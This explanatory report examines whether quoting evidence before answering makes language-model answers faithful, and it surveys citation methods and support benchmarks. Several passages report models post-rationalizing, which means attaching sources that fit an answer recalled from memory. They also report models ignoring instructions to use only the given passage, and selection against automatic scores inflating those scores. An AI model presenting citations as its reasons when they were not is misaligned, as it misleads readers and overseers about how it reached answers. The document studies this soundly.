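# Does extracting verbatim evidence before answering make language model reasoning more faithful?

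## What would make a quotation a faithful account of an answer?

Large language models write text by predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from large amounts of training text. They sometimes produce fluent falsehoods, so many developers have them show evidence. In one common design, called extract-then-answer, the model first copies or selects passages from a source document and then writes its answer. Attributed generation is a broader term for producing text whose claims have citations or quotations.

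A quotation lets a reader check a claim without reading the whole document. It also suggests that the model used the quoted words to reach its answer. Because of how these models write, that suggestion can be false even when the quotation is exact and the answer is right.

### How an answer can agree with a document without coming from it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. The computation uses the context (the question, any source documents and the text written so far). It also uses the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which store a good deal of factual information, known as the model's parametric knowledge.

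Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines the two on purpose. A search step places relevant passages in the context, and the model then answers. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who joined a text generator to an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. In slightly simplified notation, their generator computes

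p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁; θ)

which is the probability of the next token yᵢ, given the question x, a retrieved passage z, the tokens already written and the parameters θ. Nothing in the expression fixes how much z contributes and how much θ does. In extract-then-answer, the copied quotation joins the tokens already written. By the time the model gets to its answer, it can usually take that answer from the quotation, from the rest of the source or from memory.

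Lewis and colleagues found evidence that their system could answer from memory. On a set of real user questions, it answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that could only copy from the passages would have scored zero. Some passages may have held clues, so memory may not explain all of these correct answers. A passage and memory could even contribute to the same phrase. When the system wrote the title *The Sun Also Rises*, a passage mentioning the novel strongly influenced the word "Sun", but no particular passage had much influence after that word. The generator alone, prompted with "The Sun", completed the title from its parameters.

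Much newer models do the same. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) took questions with passages that answer them, then removed, blurred or replaced the information needed to answer them. One passage dated the start of compulsory education in Massachusetts to 1852, and the edited version left out both the place and the year. The researchers told 39 models to use only the passage and to reply "I don't know" if it was not enough. All 39 sometimes gave the right answer anyway, and within most model families the larger models did so more often. A few of these answers may be good guesses from what remained in the passage.

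Such cases can be detected because the document lacks the answer. Usually the document and the model's memory agree, so the output looks the same whichever one supplied it. To tell which source a model used, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, edited one decisive fact in a scientific paper, along with every mention that depended on it, and asked the model the same question about each version. They use "evidence bypass" to mean that a model answers correctly from the original and keeps that answer after the edit. Qwen3-4B, a small model, did this in 20.1% of cases. They then trained it by on-policy distillation, in which a larger model guides the smaller one's own attempts. Accuracy on the unedited papers rose from 49.0% to 52.4%, and bypass rose to 35.8%.

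Each bypass rate counts only the questions that the model first got right, so the two rates cover somewhat different questions. But accuracy on the edited papers also fell, from 44.5% to 39.2%. The bypass rate was about 5 percentage points higher on questions where the untrained model, asked without the paper, had leaned least towards the original answer, and about 20 points higher where it had leaned most. This makes memory the likely cause. A developer who scored the model on unedited papers alone would have seen only an improvement.

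### Four properties of a quoted answer

Suppose a source contains the sentence "The trial enrolled 240 adults; 60 dropped out before week 12", and the question is how many remained at week 12. If nobody left for any other reason, the answer is 180. Four properties of a model's response can vary separately:

- **Verbatim accuracy:** whether the words presented as a quotation appear in the source.
- **Support:** whether the cited text, read alone, establishes the claim.
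- **Faithfulness:** whether the evidence shown is evidence that produced the answer.
- **Correctness:** whether the answer is right.

| Case | Quotation shown | Answer | Verbatim accuracy | Support | Faithfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered quotation | "The trial enrolled 240 adults; 50 dropped out before week 12" | 190 | No | Only from the altered words | Yes, if the model subtracted using its own copy | No |
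| Exact but insufficient | "The trial enrolled 240 adults" | 180 | Yes | No | In part at most | Yes |
| Remembered answer | The full sentence | 180 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wrong arithmetic | The full sentence | 170 | Yes | For 180, but not for 170 | Yes | No |

The altered quotation is the easiest to catch, because a text search finds no match in the source. The same search would also reject "60 of the 240 adults dropped out before week 12", which changes the wording but still supports 180. A failed match is therefore not always serious, but the changed digit is, because a reader who trusts the quotation will follow a consistent calculation to a false result.

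A test that compares only answers does not detect the problem with the exact but insufficient quotation. The model must have got the number of dropouts, or the final figure, from somewhere outside the quotation.

A remembered answer is harder to detect. The training data might include a published summary of this trial that gives 180 as the number who completed 12 weeks. The model could then copy the full sentence from the source and write the 180 it has memorized, without using the 240 or the 60. A reader who checks the quotation and redoes the subtraction will find no error. The problem shows only when the source differs from what the model memorized. If a corrected version of the source put the number of dropouts at 90, the model might quote the new sentence and still answer 180.

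Almost the reverse happens when a model quotes the right evidence but subtracts incorrectly. The quotation accurately shows where the numbers came from, but the answer is wrong. This failure is more useful to readers because they can see that the mistake was in the arithmetic.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Readers can check whether a quotation is verbatim and supports the answer by comparing the response with the document. Its faithfulness depends on how the model got from the document to the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew a similar distinction between an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation.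 If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge takes it for the model's reasoning and may act on it. They suggested that this may be the worst combination of the two properties.

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) uses two extreme cases to show how far faithfulness and plausibility can diverge. A copy of all the model's parameters would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but it would convince nobody. Asking people which features they would rely on, then presenting their answers as the model's reasons, would give an entirely plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the model.

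Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human ratings of an explanation can measure only its plausibility. If people understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, they would not need the explanation. In the trial example, a panel of readers would give top marks to the answer 180 even if the model had remembered it, because the quotation is exact and sufficient. Support is easier to settle than plausibility, since a careful reader can check the quotation against the text, but the result would be the same whether the model subtracted or remembered.

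They also argued that a test of faithfulness should not depend on knowing the right answer, since an explanation has to account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. On that view, the quotation in the wrong-arithmetic case can be faithful. Because any readable explanation simplifies and will fail somewhere, they argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. The quotation that gives only the 240 could reasonably be graded as partly faithful, since it may well have contributed to the answer but cannot fully explain it.

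### The definition of a faithful citation

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, carried the idea over to citations. On their definition, a citation that links a statement to a document is faithful if three conditions hold:

1. The document was among those retrieved as context.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally affected the statement.

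The remembered answer meets the first two conditions but fails the third. Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalization for when a model produces an answer from parametric knowledge and then looks for a passage that seems to fit, perhaps only by matching words. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany already has "Berlin" stored. It may then cite a document that names Berlin as the capital, which would be a correct citation, or one that praises Berlin's night life, because the word appears there. In their experiments with one model, up to 57% of citations showed signs of post-rationalization.

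Van Dort and Heuss (2026) illustrate the danger with a medical example in *How Do LLMs Cite?*. A system recalls an answer about a drug interaction from its training and attaches a document that happens to confirm it. The clinician sees a sourced answer, although the system didn't use the source to produce it. Van Dort and Heuss distinguish between whether a source could support a claim and whether it caused the claim. The usual automatic checks test only for support, using an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text implies another.

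In post-hoc citation, a system writes the answer and then searches for sources to attach, so Wallat and colleagues class the resulting citations as unfaithful by design. A model that writes citations along with its answer may produce faithful ones, but this isn't guaranteed. Similarly, a quotation written before the answer can influence it, but the model may still take the answer from elsewhere.

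Under this definition, a citation can fail even when it accurately reports where an answer came from. In the wrong-arithmetic case, the document caused the statement that 170 people remained but does not support it, so the citation fails the second condition. Assessing support and causal dependence separately avoids this problem and shows which of the two failed.

However, causal dependence is hard to establish. Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. First, if the relevant information in the cited document changes, the model should either give a different statement or reach the old one by another route, such as other evidence or memory. Second, adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same.

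If an experimenter changes 60 to 90 in the trial report and the model still answers 180, the model probably never used the document. But it may have subtracted the first time and fallen back on memory only when the document conflicted with what it remembered. An unchanged answer is therefore strong evidence that the original answer did not depend on the document, particularly over many examples, but it does not quite prove this for any one of them. A changed answer is not proof of faithfulness either. Lyu and colleagues point out that tests of necessary conditions can disprove faithfulness but cannot prove it, although each test an explanation passes gives some more reason for confidence.

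A quotation that fits the answer is even weaker evidence. *Breaking the Chain* (2026), a study of intermediate structures that models write before deciding, separates self-consistency from causal reliance. In the trial, self-consistency would mean that the quoted numbers, correctly subtracted, give the model's own answer. The paper notes that a model could reach the same answer through a shortcut from the input, so its stricter measure also requires the answer to still follow from the intermediate text after someone edits it.

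Van Dort and Heuss go further and argue that judging faithfulness requires looking inside the model, since identical text can come from a document or from memory. That is true of a single response. Comparing responses to altered documents gives some evidence of whether the model depends on the document, but it cannot show the mechanism. Their study of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct traced citations largely to shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in the question and the document. The process that added a citation could therefore run separately from the one that produced the answer. The study covered one fairly small model, and its internal analysis used single-fact questions built on one template, so the mechanism may differ in other models or on other questions.

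### Three meanings of "faithful"

Researchers in this field often use different terms for similar work. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers and found that 75% referred to citing evidence, 62% to attributing and 13% to quoting. They sorted 300 evaluation measures into seven dimensions, including attribution, citation and correctness, but none covers whether the model actually used the source to generate the text.

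"Faithful" has at least three meanings. Some researchers use it for support: Wallat and colleagues note that others write "answer faithfulness" for what they call citation correctness. Others use it for context-following, giving the answer the context supports when it conflicts with the model's parametric knowledge. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for geographic questions, uses the word in roughly this sense and separates it from correctness about the world. If the trial report misprinted the number of dropouts, a model that followed the report would give an answer that was faithful in this sense but wrong. Zhang and colleagues also count declining to answer as faithful when the context is insufficient. The third meaning is the causal one.

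Even a causal definition of faithfulness must specify what an account is faithful to. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, distinguish faithfulness within a reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final answer, from faithfulness to the evidence. A model can cite the wrong passage even if it describes its search accurately, and it can cite the right one after careless reasoning.

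From here on, "faithfulness" always means that the evidence shown produced the answer. This report calls "support" and "context-following" by those names, even where researchers call them faithfulness.

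## How do models extract evidence and answer from it?

Extraction methods differ mainly in when the model writes its evidence and how the developer makes sure that quotations match the source. The model can write its evidence before the answer, between the answer's claims, or after the answer. To make sure a quotation matches, the developer can tell the model to copy exactly, compare the quotation with the source, block every token that would depart from the source, or have the model name a sentence that ordinary software then copies.

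Some systems retrieve evidence before the model writes but still put their quotations last, so the time of retrieval doesn't determine when a system quotes. In Schreieder and colleagues' survey, 58% of the 126 approaches that use outside sources retrieve evidence before the model writes, and 18% search for it afterward. In most of the rest, the user supplies the source.

### Quoting before the answer

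The simplest extract-then-answer method is a prompt. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, recommends one for long documents. In its example, Claude acts as a physician's assistant and receives a patient's symptoms, records and appointment history. The prompt then sets two tasks:

1. Find quotes in the records and appointment history that bear on the diagnosis, and put them between tags marked "quotes".
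2. Based on these quotes, list whatever would help the doctor diagnose the patient, between tags marked "info".

Anthropic's reason is that quoting helps the model focus on the relevant content and ignore the rest. That fits with how these models generate text, because once a model has copied "60 dropped out before week 12", those words appear just before its answer rather than only somewhere in a long report.

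However, the model extracts the quotes and answers in one response, with the documents still in context. Nothing forces it to answer only "based on these quotes", and it could hardly help with a diagnosis without some general medical knowledge. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) goes further and splits selecting source text and writing into separate steps.

### Alternating quotations and claims

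A long answer makes many claims, and a block of quotations at the top leaves the reader to match them up. ReClaim, a method from Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Ground Every Sentence*, alternates the two. Given a question and some retrieved passages, it produces

r₁, c₁, r₂, c₂ … rₙ, cₙ

Each reference rᵢ is one or more sentences copied from the passages, and each claim cᵢ is the part of the answer based on rᵢ. The claims joined together form the answer. In one example, the question is why a dryer sheet helps with a staticky shirt. The reference describes how the sheet's coating stops static, and the claim restates that explanation.

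ReClaim comes in two versions. In the unified version, one model writes the whole sequence with the question and all the passages in its context. The other version uses two models that take turns:

1. The reference model reads the question, the passages and everything written so far, and writes the next reference.
2. The claim model reads only the references and the earlier claims, and writes the next claim. It sees neither the passages nor the question.
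3. The reference model takes over again.

Xia and colleagues trained the ReClaim models to write evidence first, using about 13,000 examples built from answers that language models had already written. A large model split each answer into clauses and looked for the smallest set of source sentences that supported each clause. The researchers discarded an example if a cited sentence was missing from the passages, or if an entailment model put the probability of support below 0.8. They then placed each reference before its clause.

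Writing out the references often more than doubles the length of the response, and Xia and colleagues note that ReClaim is limited on questions that require combining several sources. Answers that depend on inference are also hard to support with a quotation. The figure 180, for example, appears nowhere in the trial report. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues have a model produce the answer along with a structured record of where each sentence came from, partly to separate direct quotation from more complex reasoning.

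### Answering first and quoting afterwards

GopherCite, an early and influential quoting system, gives its answer before the supporting quotation. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) built it at DeepMind from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, and described it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. The system sends the user's question to Google Search and shows the model as much of a result page as will fit in its context. The model then writes one string with three marked parts: a claim, the title of a document, and a quotation from that document. For a question about the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*, the claim is "A Great Dane dog", and the quotation is a sentence that mentions the characters' "talking Great Dane".

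Because the model writes from left to right, the probability of a response splits into two factors:

P(answer, evidence | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) × P(evidence | answer, question, c)

Here c stands for the retrieved documents. The first factor doesn't include the quotation, so the quotation cannot influence the answer. Because the answer comes first, the researchers could score it on its own, or give the model a claim and have it find the evidence.

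They trained the system in stages and repeated the cycle several times:

1. They prompted Gopher with a few worked examples to produce tens of thousands of candidate responses. Paid raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation supported it. About 5,000 good responses served to fine-tune the model.
2. Raters compared pairs of responses. From 33,242 rated pairs, a smaller model learned to predict which response people would prefer. This reward model saw the quotation but not the full document, just like the raters.
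3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the main model to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for quotations that did not match the source.

The system could also draw up to 64 candidate responses and return the one with the highest reward. Each quotation came after its answer and so could not change it, but it could affect which answer the user saw. On 115 questions that people had typed into Google, raters found 50% of the fine-tuned model's first responses both plausible and supported. Picking the best of 64 raised this to 80%, close to the 83.5% for answers and evidence chosen by human annotators. On 121 questions from ELI5, a collection from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", the best version reached 67%. With so few questions, each figure is uncertain by about 6 to 8 percentage points either way.

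GopherCite could also answer "I don't know" when the best candidate's reward fell below a chosen threshold. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, over 90% of its responses to the Google questions and over 80% of those to the ELI5 questions were plausible and supported. A threshold on the reward worked better than a threshold on the probability the model itself assigned to the response.

A supported answer could still be false. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, raters found 59% of the responses plausible and supported but only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues were also clear that they rewarded agreement between answer and evidence but did not try to guarantee that the evidence was the reason for the answer.

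Some commercial systems use the same order. In the "accurate" mode of Cohere's *RAG Citations*, the model finishes its answer and then adds citations linking parts of it to documents. Cohere's model, like GopherCite, has the documents in its context while it answers. As a comparison for ReClaim, Xia and colleagues tested post-hoc citation on answers that Llama 3 8B, a small model, had written from memory. The system searched 100 passages per question for citations, and an entailment model judged only 11% to 17% of the answers' sentences to be supported, depending on the dataset. The figure was 32% to 52% when the model read five passages before answering and the system then looked for citations among those passages.

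### Making the copy exact

Models given instructions and examples copy text exactly most of the time. After fine-tuning, GopherCite's model quoted perfectly in about 75% of cases without further help. When Xia and colleagues prompted a model with three examples of the ReClaim format, 72% to 78% of the reference text matched the passages. Both results come from models released between 2021 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about the best current ones.

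Software can find the failures by searching the source for the exact quotation, then rejecting or repairing it if there is no match. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested a repair of this kind in FullCite, a system that follows every claim with a document identifier and a verbatim snippet. They had noticed that models often miss an exact match by only a few tokens, so their software replaces a faulty snippet with the most similar passage in the named document, provided the similarity meets a threshold of 0.7. Similarity is the number of distinct words the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either.

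Suppose a model copies the sentence from the trial report but writes 50 instead of 60. The two versions share 10 of 12 distinct words, a similarity of 0.83, so the software would restore the correct sentence. In FullCite, the model has already written the claim by then, so the repair only gives the reader a real passage to check. In a quote-first system, the same repair could mislead the reader, because the model would have subtracted 50 and answered 190, while the reader would see an exact quotation with 60 in it instead of the text the model used.

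Constrained decoding prevents the mismatch in the first place. Before the model picks each token, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero. What it forbids depends on which part of the response the model is writing. FullCite's decoder tracks three states:

1. **Claim.** The model writes freely until it opens a citation.
2. **Document identifier.** The decoder allows only tokens that spell the identifier of a document in the context, followed by the marker that opens a snippet.
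3. **Snippet.** The decoder allows only tokens that keep the snippet identical to text in the source, or that close the citation. The model can then begin another claim.

GopherCite's decoder works in much the same way, with document titles as identifiers. It has seven states because it counts the start, the end and the gaps between parts separately.

In the trial example, suppose the model has copied "The trial enrolled 240 adults;" and these words occur only once in the source. If the quotation continues, the next number has to be 60, even if the model assigns a higher probability to 50. But GopherCite's decoder accepts any unbroken stretch of source text, so the model could stop there and leave out the number of dropouts. ReClaim prevents this by storing the source sentences in a prefix tree, where sentences that begin with the same tokens share a path until they differ. The model has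 to finish copying one sentence before it can copy another or begin a claim.

Strict rules can also make a response fail. If FullCite's model breaks the format, the system retries up to three times with more randomness, and discards the output if it still fails.

Constrained decoding guarantees that the quoted words come from the source, but the model still selects which words to copy. Menick and colleagues tested this method on Gopher before any fine-tuning, and raters judged only 21% of its responses to the ELI5 questions both plausible and supported. The figure was 42% in another setup, where Gopher wrote an answer without evidence and software then picked the most similar source sentences. The answers also differed between the two setups, so the choice of quotation may not explain the whole gap.

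### Having software copy the passage

A model does not need to retype a passage to quote it. With Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature for developers, the process has four steps:

1. Software splits each document into sentences, or uses blocks that the developer has prepared.
2. The model receives the divided documents along with the question.
3. It writes an answer with citations in a standard format.
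4. Software turns each citation into the quoted text and its location.

For a document that reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", the developer receives the claim "the grass is green" with the matching sentence and its position, characters 0 to 20. For PDF files, the position is a range of pages. The quoted text does not count towards the model's output, which makes long quotations cheaper.

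In May 2026, Anthropic's documentation for *Citations* described citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. This ensures that the cited text is verbatim, but not that it supports the claim, since a model could still cite a sentence about grass for a claim about the sky. Some claims may also have no citation. When developers use the feature to extract particular values from a document, Anthropic advises them to check that each value has a citation.

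The software developer Simon Willison traces the idea behind Anthropic's feature to a pattern that Matt Yeung called Deterministic Quoting, in which the system copies quotations straight from the source so that the model cannot alter them. Willison considered the pattern a great idea but difficult to build, and he welcomed Anthropic's feature because it handles the difficult part.

In its guide to citation formatting, OpenAI similarly recommends that the model write a short source identifier and that the developer's software work out the exact lines to highlight. It warns that combining these tasks too early tends to cause formatting errors. Some interfaces don't include the cited passage. In an example response from OpenAI's file search tool, each citation gives a file name and a position in the answer, so the reader would have to find the evidence in the file.

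### Quoting from memory

All of these methods put a source in the context at some point. A model can also reproduce text it memorized in training, and Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, trained models to do this more often. Their method, Quote-Tuning, gives the model a question without documents and rewards answers whose wording appears in a trusted text collection, in this case Wikipedia.

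The reward is a measure called the QUIP score. Software takes every string of 25 consecutive characters in the answer and looks it up in an index of the collection:

QUIP = (25-character strings found in the collection) ÷ (all 25-character strings in the answer)

If the collection contained the sentence from the trial report, an exact copy would score 100%. Changing 60 to 50 would alter 25 of the sentence's 36 strings and lower the score to about 31%, unless any of the altered strings appeared elsewhere in the collection.

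Training then takes three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. Software picks two answers of similar length, one with a clearly higher QUIP score, and labels that one as preferred. If no pair qualifies, it drops the question.
3. Direct preference optimization, a training method that learns from such pairs, makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. No human ratings are involved.

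Training raised Llama 2 7B's average score on questions from Google users from 34.9% to 54.5%. Without this training, telling the model to use information attributable to Wikipedia gave a score of 36.2%. Training also raised the score on ELI5 questions, which were not part of the training, from 26.8% to 41.4%. In one example, the original model named LeBron James as the winner of the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards. The trained model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and used Wikipedia's phrasing about his record six awards.

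The score is limited as a test of evidence. It measures matching text, so an answer could score well by joining genuine fragments into a false statement. The index shows only that a string exists in the collection, so the reader still has to find the page. A match also does not prove that the model learned the words from Wikipedia, since other websites copy it. Finally, the quoted words are part of the answer, so the answer has no separate evidence to depend on.

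### What the order of writing implies

The table compares the main methods. The last column lists what the model has in its context as it writes the answer. In every case, the model can also use its parametric knowledge.

| Method | When the evidence appears | How copying is secured | Context for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote-first prompt | Before the answer | Instruction | Question, full source, quotations |
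| ReClaim, one model | Before each claim | Constrained decoding | Question, all passages, references and claims so far |
| ReClaim, two models | Before each claim | Constrained decoding | References and claims so far |
| GopherCite | After the answer | Constrained decoding, plus a penalty in training | Question, retrieved text |
| FullCite | After each claim | Instruction, repair or constrained decoding | Question, documents, claims and citations so far |
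| Anthropic's Citations | Attached to each claim | Software copies the passage | Question, documents |
| Quote-Tuning | Within the answer | Reward in training | Question |

Wallat and colleagues treat citations written along with an answer as a kind of self-explanation, and compare them to two older designs: explaining before predicting, and predicting before explaining. The difference is easy to write down. Let x be the question, d the source, q the quotation and a the answer:

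- Quote first: P(q | x, d) × P(a | x, d, q)
- Answer first: P(a | x, d) × P(q | x, d, a)

The written quotation can influence the answer only when the model writes the quotation first. Even then, the answer can also depend on the source d, which remains in the second factor, and on the model's parameters, which the notation omits. Post-rationalization is therefore possible in either order.

A citation written after the answer can still be faithful to its document. GopherCite may read the page about *Scooby-Doo*, take "Great Dane" from it and then copy the sentence it used. That sentence affected the answer when the model read it in the source, even though the copy came too late to do so.

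Even when a reply opens with a quotation, the model may have already reached its answer in a long reasoning trace. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort thinks before almost every reply.

ReClaim offers some evidence that writing a reference before each claim doesn't ensure that the reference supports the claim. Both versions of the method copy each reference exactly before writing its claim. An entailment model judged about 69% of claims to be supported by their references in the unified version, averaged over three datasets, against about 91% in the version with a separate claim model that can't see the source passages. Xia and colleagues concluded that the unified training had failed to teach the model to base its claims only on the preceding reference. The two versions were also trained differently, so hiding the passages may not account for the whole difference. Even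 the separate claim model can add information from its training, and its claims can draw on any earlier reference, not just the one displayed beside them.

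## How do datasets measure whether a citation supports a claim?

An entailment model produced the ReClaim figures of 69% and 91%. Many published results on citations use an automatic judge like this, which may be a small entailment model or a prompted large language model. Researchers check these judges against human labels, so a support score depends on what the annotators were asked to decide and how closely the judge matches them.

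### The human standard

The usual standard for human evaluation is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google developed in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A sentence meets it if a typical reader, given the source, would agree that "According to the source, [sentence]." AIS does not assess truth, so a sentence can meet the standard even if the source is wrong. AIS also allows simple reasoning, so the trial report supports "180 adults remained at week 12" if nobody left for any other reason.

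Many sentences make sense only in context. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". Annotators judge whether a source supports the full meaning, that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A source that gives his birth date and the album's release date supports this even if it doesn't state his age.

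The annotators work in two steps:

1. They see the output and any earlier conversation, but not the source. They decide whether they can understand everything the output conveys. If they can't, they stop there.
2. They see the source and decide whether it fully supports all of that information. A single altered detail is enough for a "no".

Rashkin and colleagues hide the source from annotators at first because readers tend to use it to make sense of an unclear sentence. Five annotators judge each output, and the majority decides.

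Across four datasets of conversations, news summaries and table descriptions, pairs of annotators agreed 88% to 92% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79. When two of the researchers rated 50 examples from each of two datasets, their alpha with the annotators was lower, at 0.61 and 0.54, mostly because the researchers were stricter. In one disputed case, the answer named John Adams, but the name appeared in the source only as "adams".

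A text can have a high AIS score without being good. A summarizer that copied whole sentences from news articles scored 99.4%, while the summaries that journalists wrote for the same collection scored 54.1%.

### Citation recall and precision

Human rating is slow. Even practiced AIS annotators took over a minute per conversational answer and more than four minutes per summary. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automated the rating with ALCE, a benchmark of 3,000 questions from three datasets. Systems answer each question and cite passages of about 100 words. ALCE usually treats each sentence of the answer as one statement.

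An entailment model computes φ(premise, statement), which is 1 if the premise implies the statement and 0 if it does not. Let Cᵢ be the set of passages cited for statement sᵢ. Then

recall(sᵢ) = 1 if Cᵢ is not empty and φ(all passages in Cᵢ joined together, sᵢ) = 1, and 0 otherwise.

The answer's citation recall is the average over its statements. Precision applies to each citation c. A citation is "irrelevant" if both of these hold:

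- φ(c, sᵢ) = 0, so the passage does not support the statement alone.
- φ(Cᵢ without c, sᵢ) = 1, so the other cited passages support it without help.

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The answer's citation precision is the average score of all its citations.

Suppose a system has retrieved three passages about the trial:

- **A:** "The trial enrolled 240 adults; 60 dropped out before week 12."
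- **B:** "The trial's two groups lost equal numbers of people before week 12."
- **C:** "Earlier trials of the drug lasted eight weeks."

It writes three sentences with four citations. If the entailment model makes no mistakes, the scores are:

| Sentence | Cited passages | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 240 adults. | A, C | 1 | A = 1, C = 0 |
| Each group lost 30 people before week 12. | A, B | 1 | A = 1, B = 1 |
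| Most of them left because of side effects. | None | 0 | None to score |

Recall is 2/3 and precision is 3/4. Passage C is irrelevant because A supports the first sentence without it. Neither A nor B supports the second sentence alone, but they do together, so both count as relevant. If the system had also cited C for the third sentence, recall would have stayed the same and precision would have fallen to 3/5.

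The rule mishandles partial support. Suppose a sentence gives both the enrollment and the number of dropouts, and cites A and a registry entry that gives only the enrollment. The entry confirms half of the sentence, but it counts as irrelevant because A alone supports the whole sentence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and tried asking ChatGPT to identify partial support, with poor results.

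Human raters judged a sample of the same answers and agreed with ALCE on 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments. When ALCE marked a citation as irrelevant, the raters agreed only 66.1% of the time. The average scores were much closer. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with answers in Wikipedia, ChatGPT's citation recall was 75.3% when scored by ALCE and 74.7% when scored by people. ALCE is therefore better at comparing systems than at checking a particular citation.

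Even the average automatic and human scores diverge when a system optimizes for the automatic score. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On ASQA, this raised recall by 8.6 percentage points in ALCE's automatic evaluation but by only 4.6 in human evaluation. A system can also score well by copying. Returning the first two sentences of the top search result, with a citation to that result, gave a recall of 98.7%. These copied answers covered only 18.9% of the correct short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT, so ALCE reports correctness separately.

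### Training classifiers to judge support

By 2024, several datasets contained human judgments of whether a citation supports a claim, but they used different labels. Some had two categories and others had three, such as full, partial and no support. For *AttributionBench* (2024), Li, Yue and colleagues sampled seven of these datasets and converted every label to "attributable" or "not attributable", with equal numbers of each. The material includes expert-written questions, answers from commercial search engines and conversational replies. Four of the datasets provide 13,322 training examples and 1,610 test examples. The other three provide 1,686 examples for testing classifiers on datasets they were not trained on.

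The benchmark's measure is macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of the judge's uses of that label that are right (P) with the share of that label's true cases that the judge finds (R):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two labels' F1 scores. With balanced labels, random guessing would give about 50%.

After training on these examples, GPT-3.5 averaged 77.7% on the four familiar collections and 81.9% on the three unfamiliar ones. The best averages for any trained model were 78.5% on the familiar collections and 84.2% on the unfamiliar ones, the latter from a model with only 3 billion parameters that had already been trained on related tasks. GPT-4, instructed to reason but given no extra training, averaged 73.3% and 78.9%. No model exceeded 62% on ExpertQA, the collection of questions from experts.

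To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 321 errors made by GPT-3.5 when it judged citations without fine-tuning and wrote out its reasoning. In 66% of them, the judge missed or misread a detail. For example, one source described a man who seemed to have been a party leader and "fell out of favor with the regime", and the judge accepted the claim that he "became a traitor". Another 26.8% arose because the annotators had more information than the judge. They had often read the whole web page, while the judge received only an excerpt that someone had copied from it.

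These errors came from an untrained judge, so they only partly explain why trained classifiers stopped improving. But excerpts that omit parts of the page the annotators saw limit both the judge and the classifiers, since neither can reliably infer a label that depended on the missing parts. Adding the question and the full answer to the judge's input didn't help either. The judge began to reject citations that supported a claim but did not answer the question.

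One of the paper's examples shows that the labels are hard to settle. The claim is that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. The excerpt says that by 2026 Ireland will not have been in "the finals" since a campaign "24 years earlier". The original annotators accepted the claim, while Li and colleagues considered the excerpt insufficient and treated the case as a labelling problem. But 24 years before 2026 is 2002, so the original label is at least defensible.

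### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how common such problems are. They drew 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, in which a judge decides whether a document supports a statement. Checking all of them by hand would have taken too long, so they narrowed the set:

1. Four language models judged every example and explained their verdicts.
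2. The researchers kept the examples where at least one model disagreed with the original label.
3. Three further automatic checks assessed whether the model's explanation was complete, coherent and sound. This left 344 examples.
4. Two people examined each of these.

The original label was wrong in 117 cases (6.7% of the whole set), and the example was ambiguous in 159 (9.1%). The model was wrong in only 68. Nobody examined the other 1,405 examples, so any mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators remain. Seo and colleagues warn against applying these rates to the full benchmarks, because they had filtered and rebalanced their sample.

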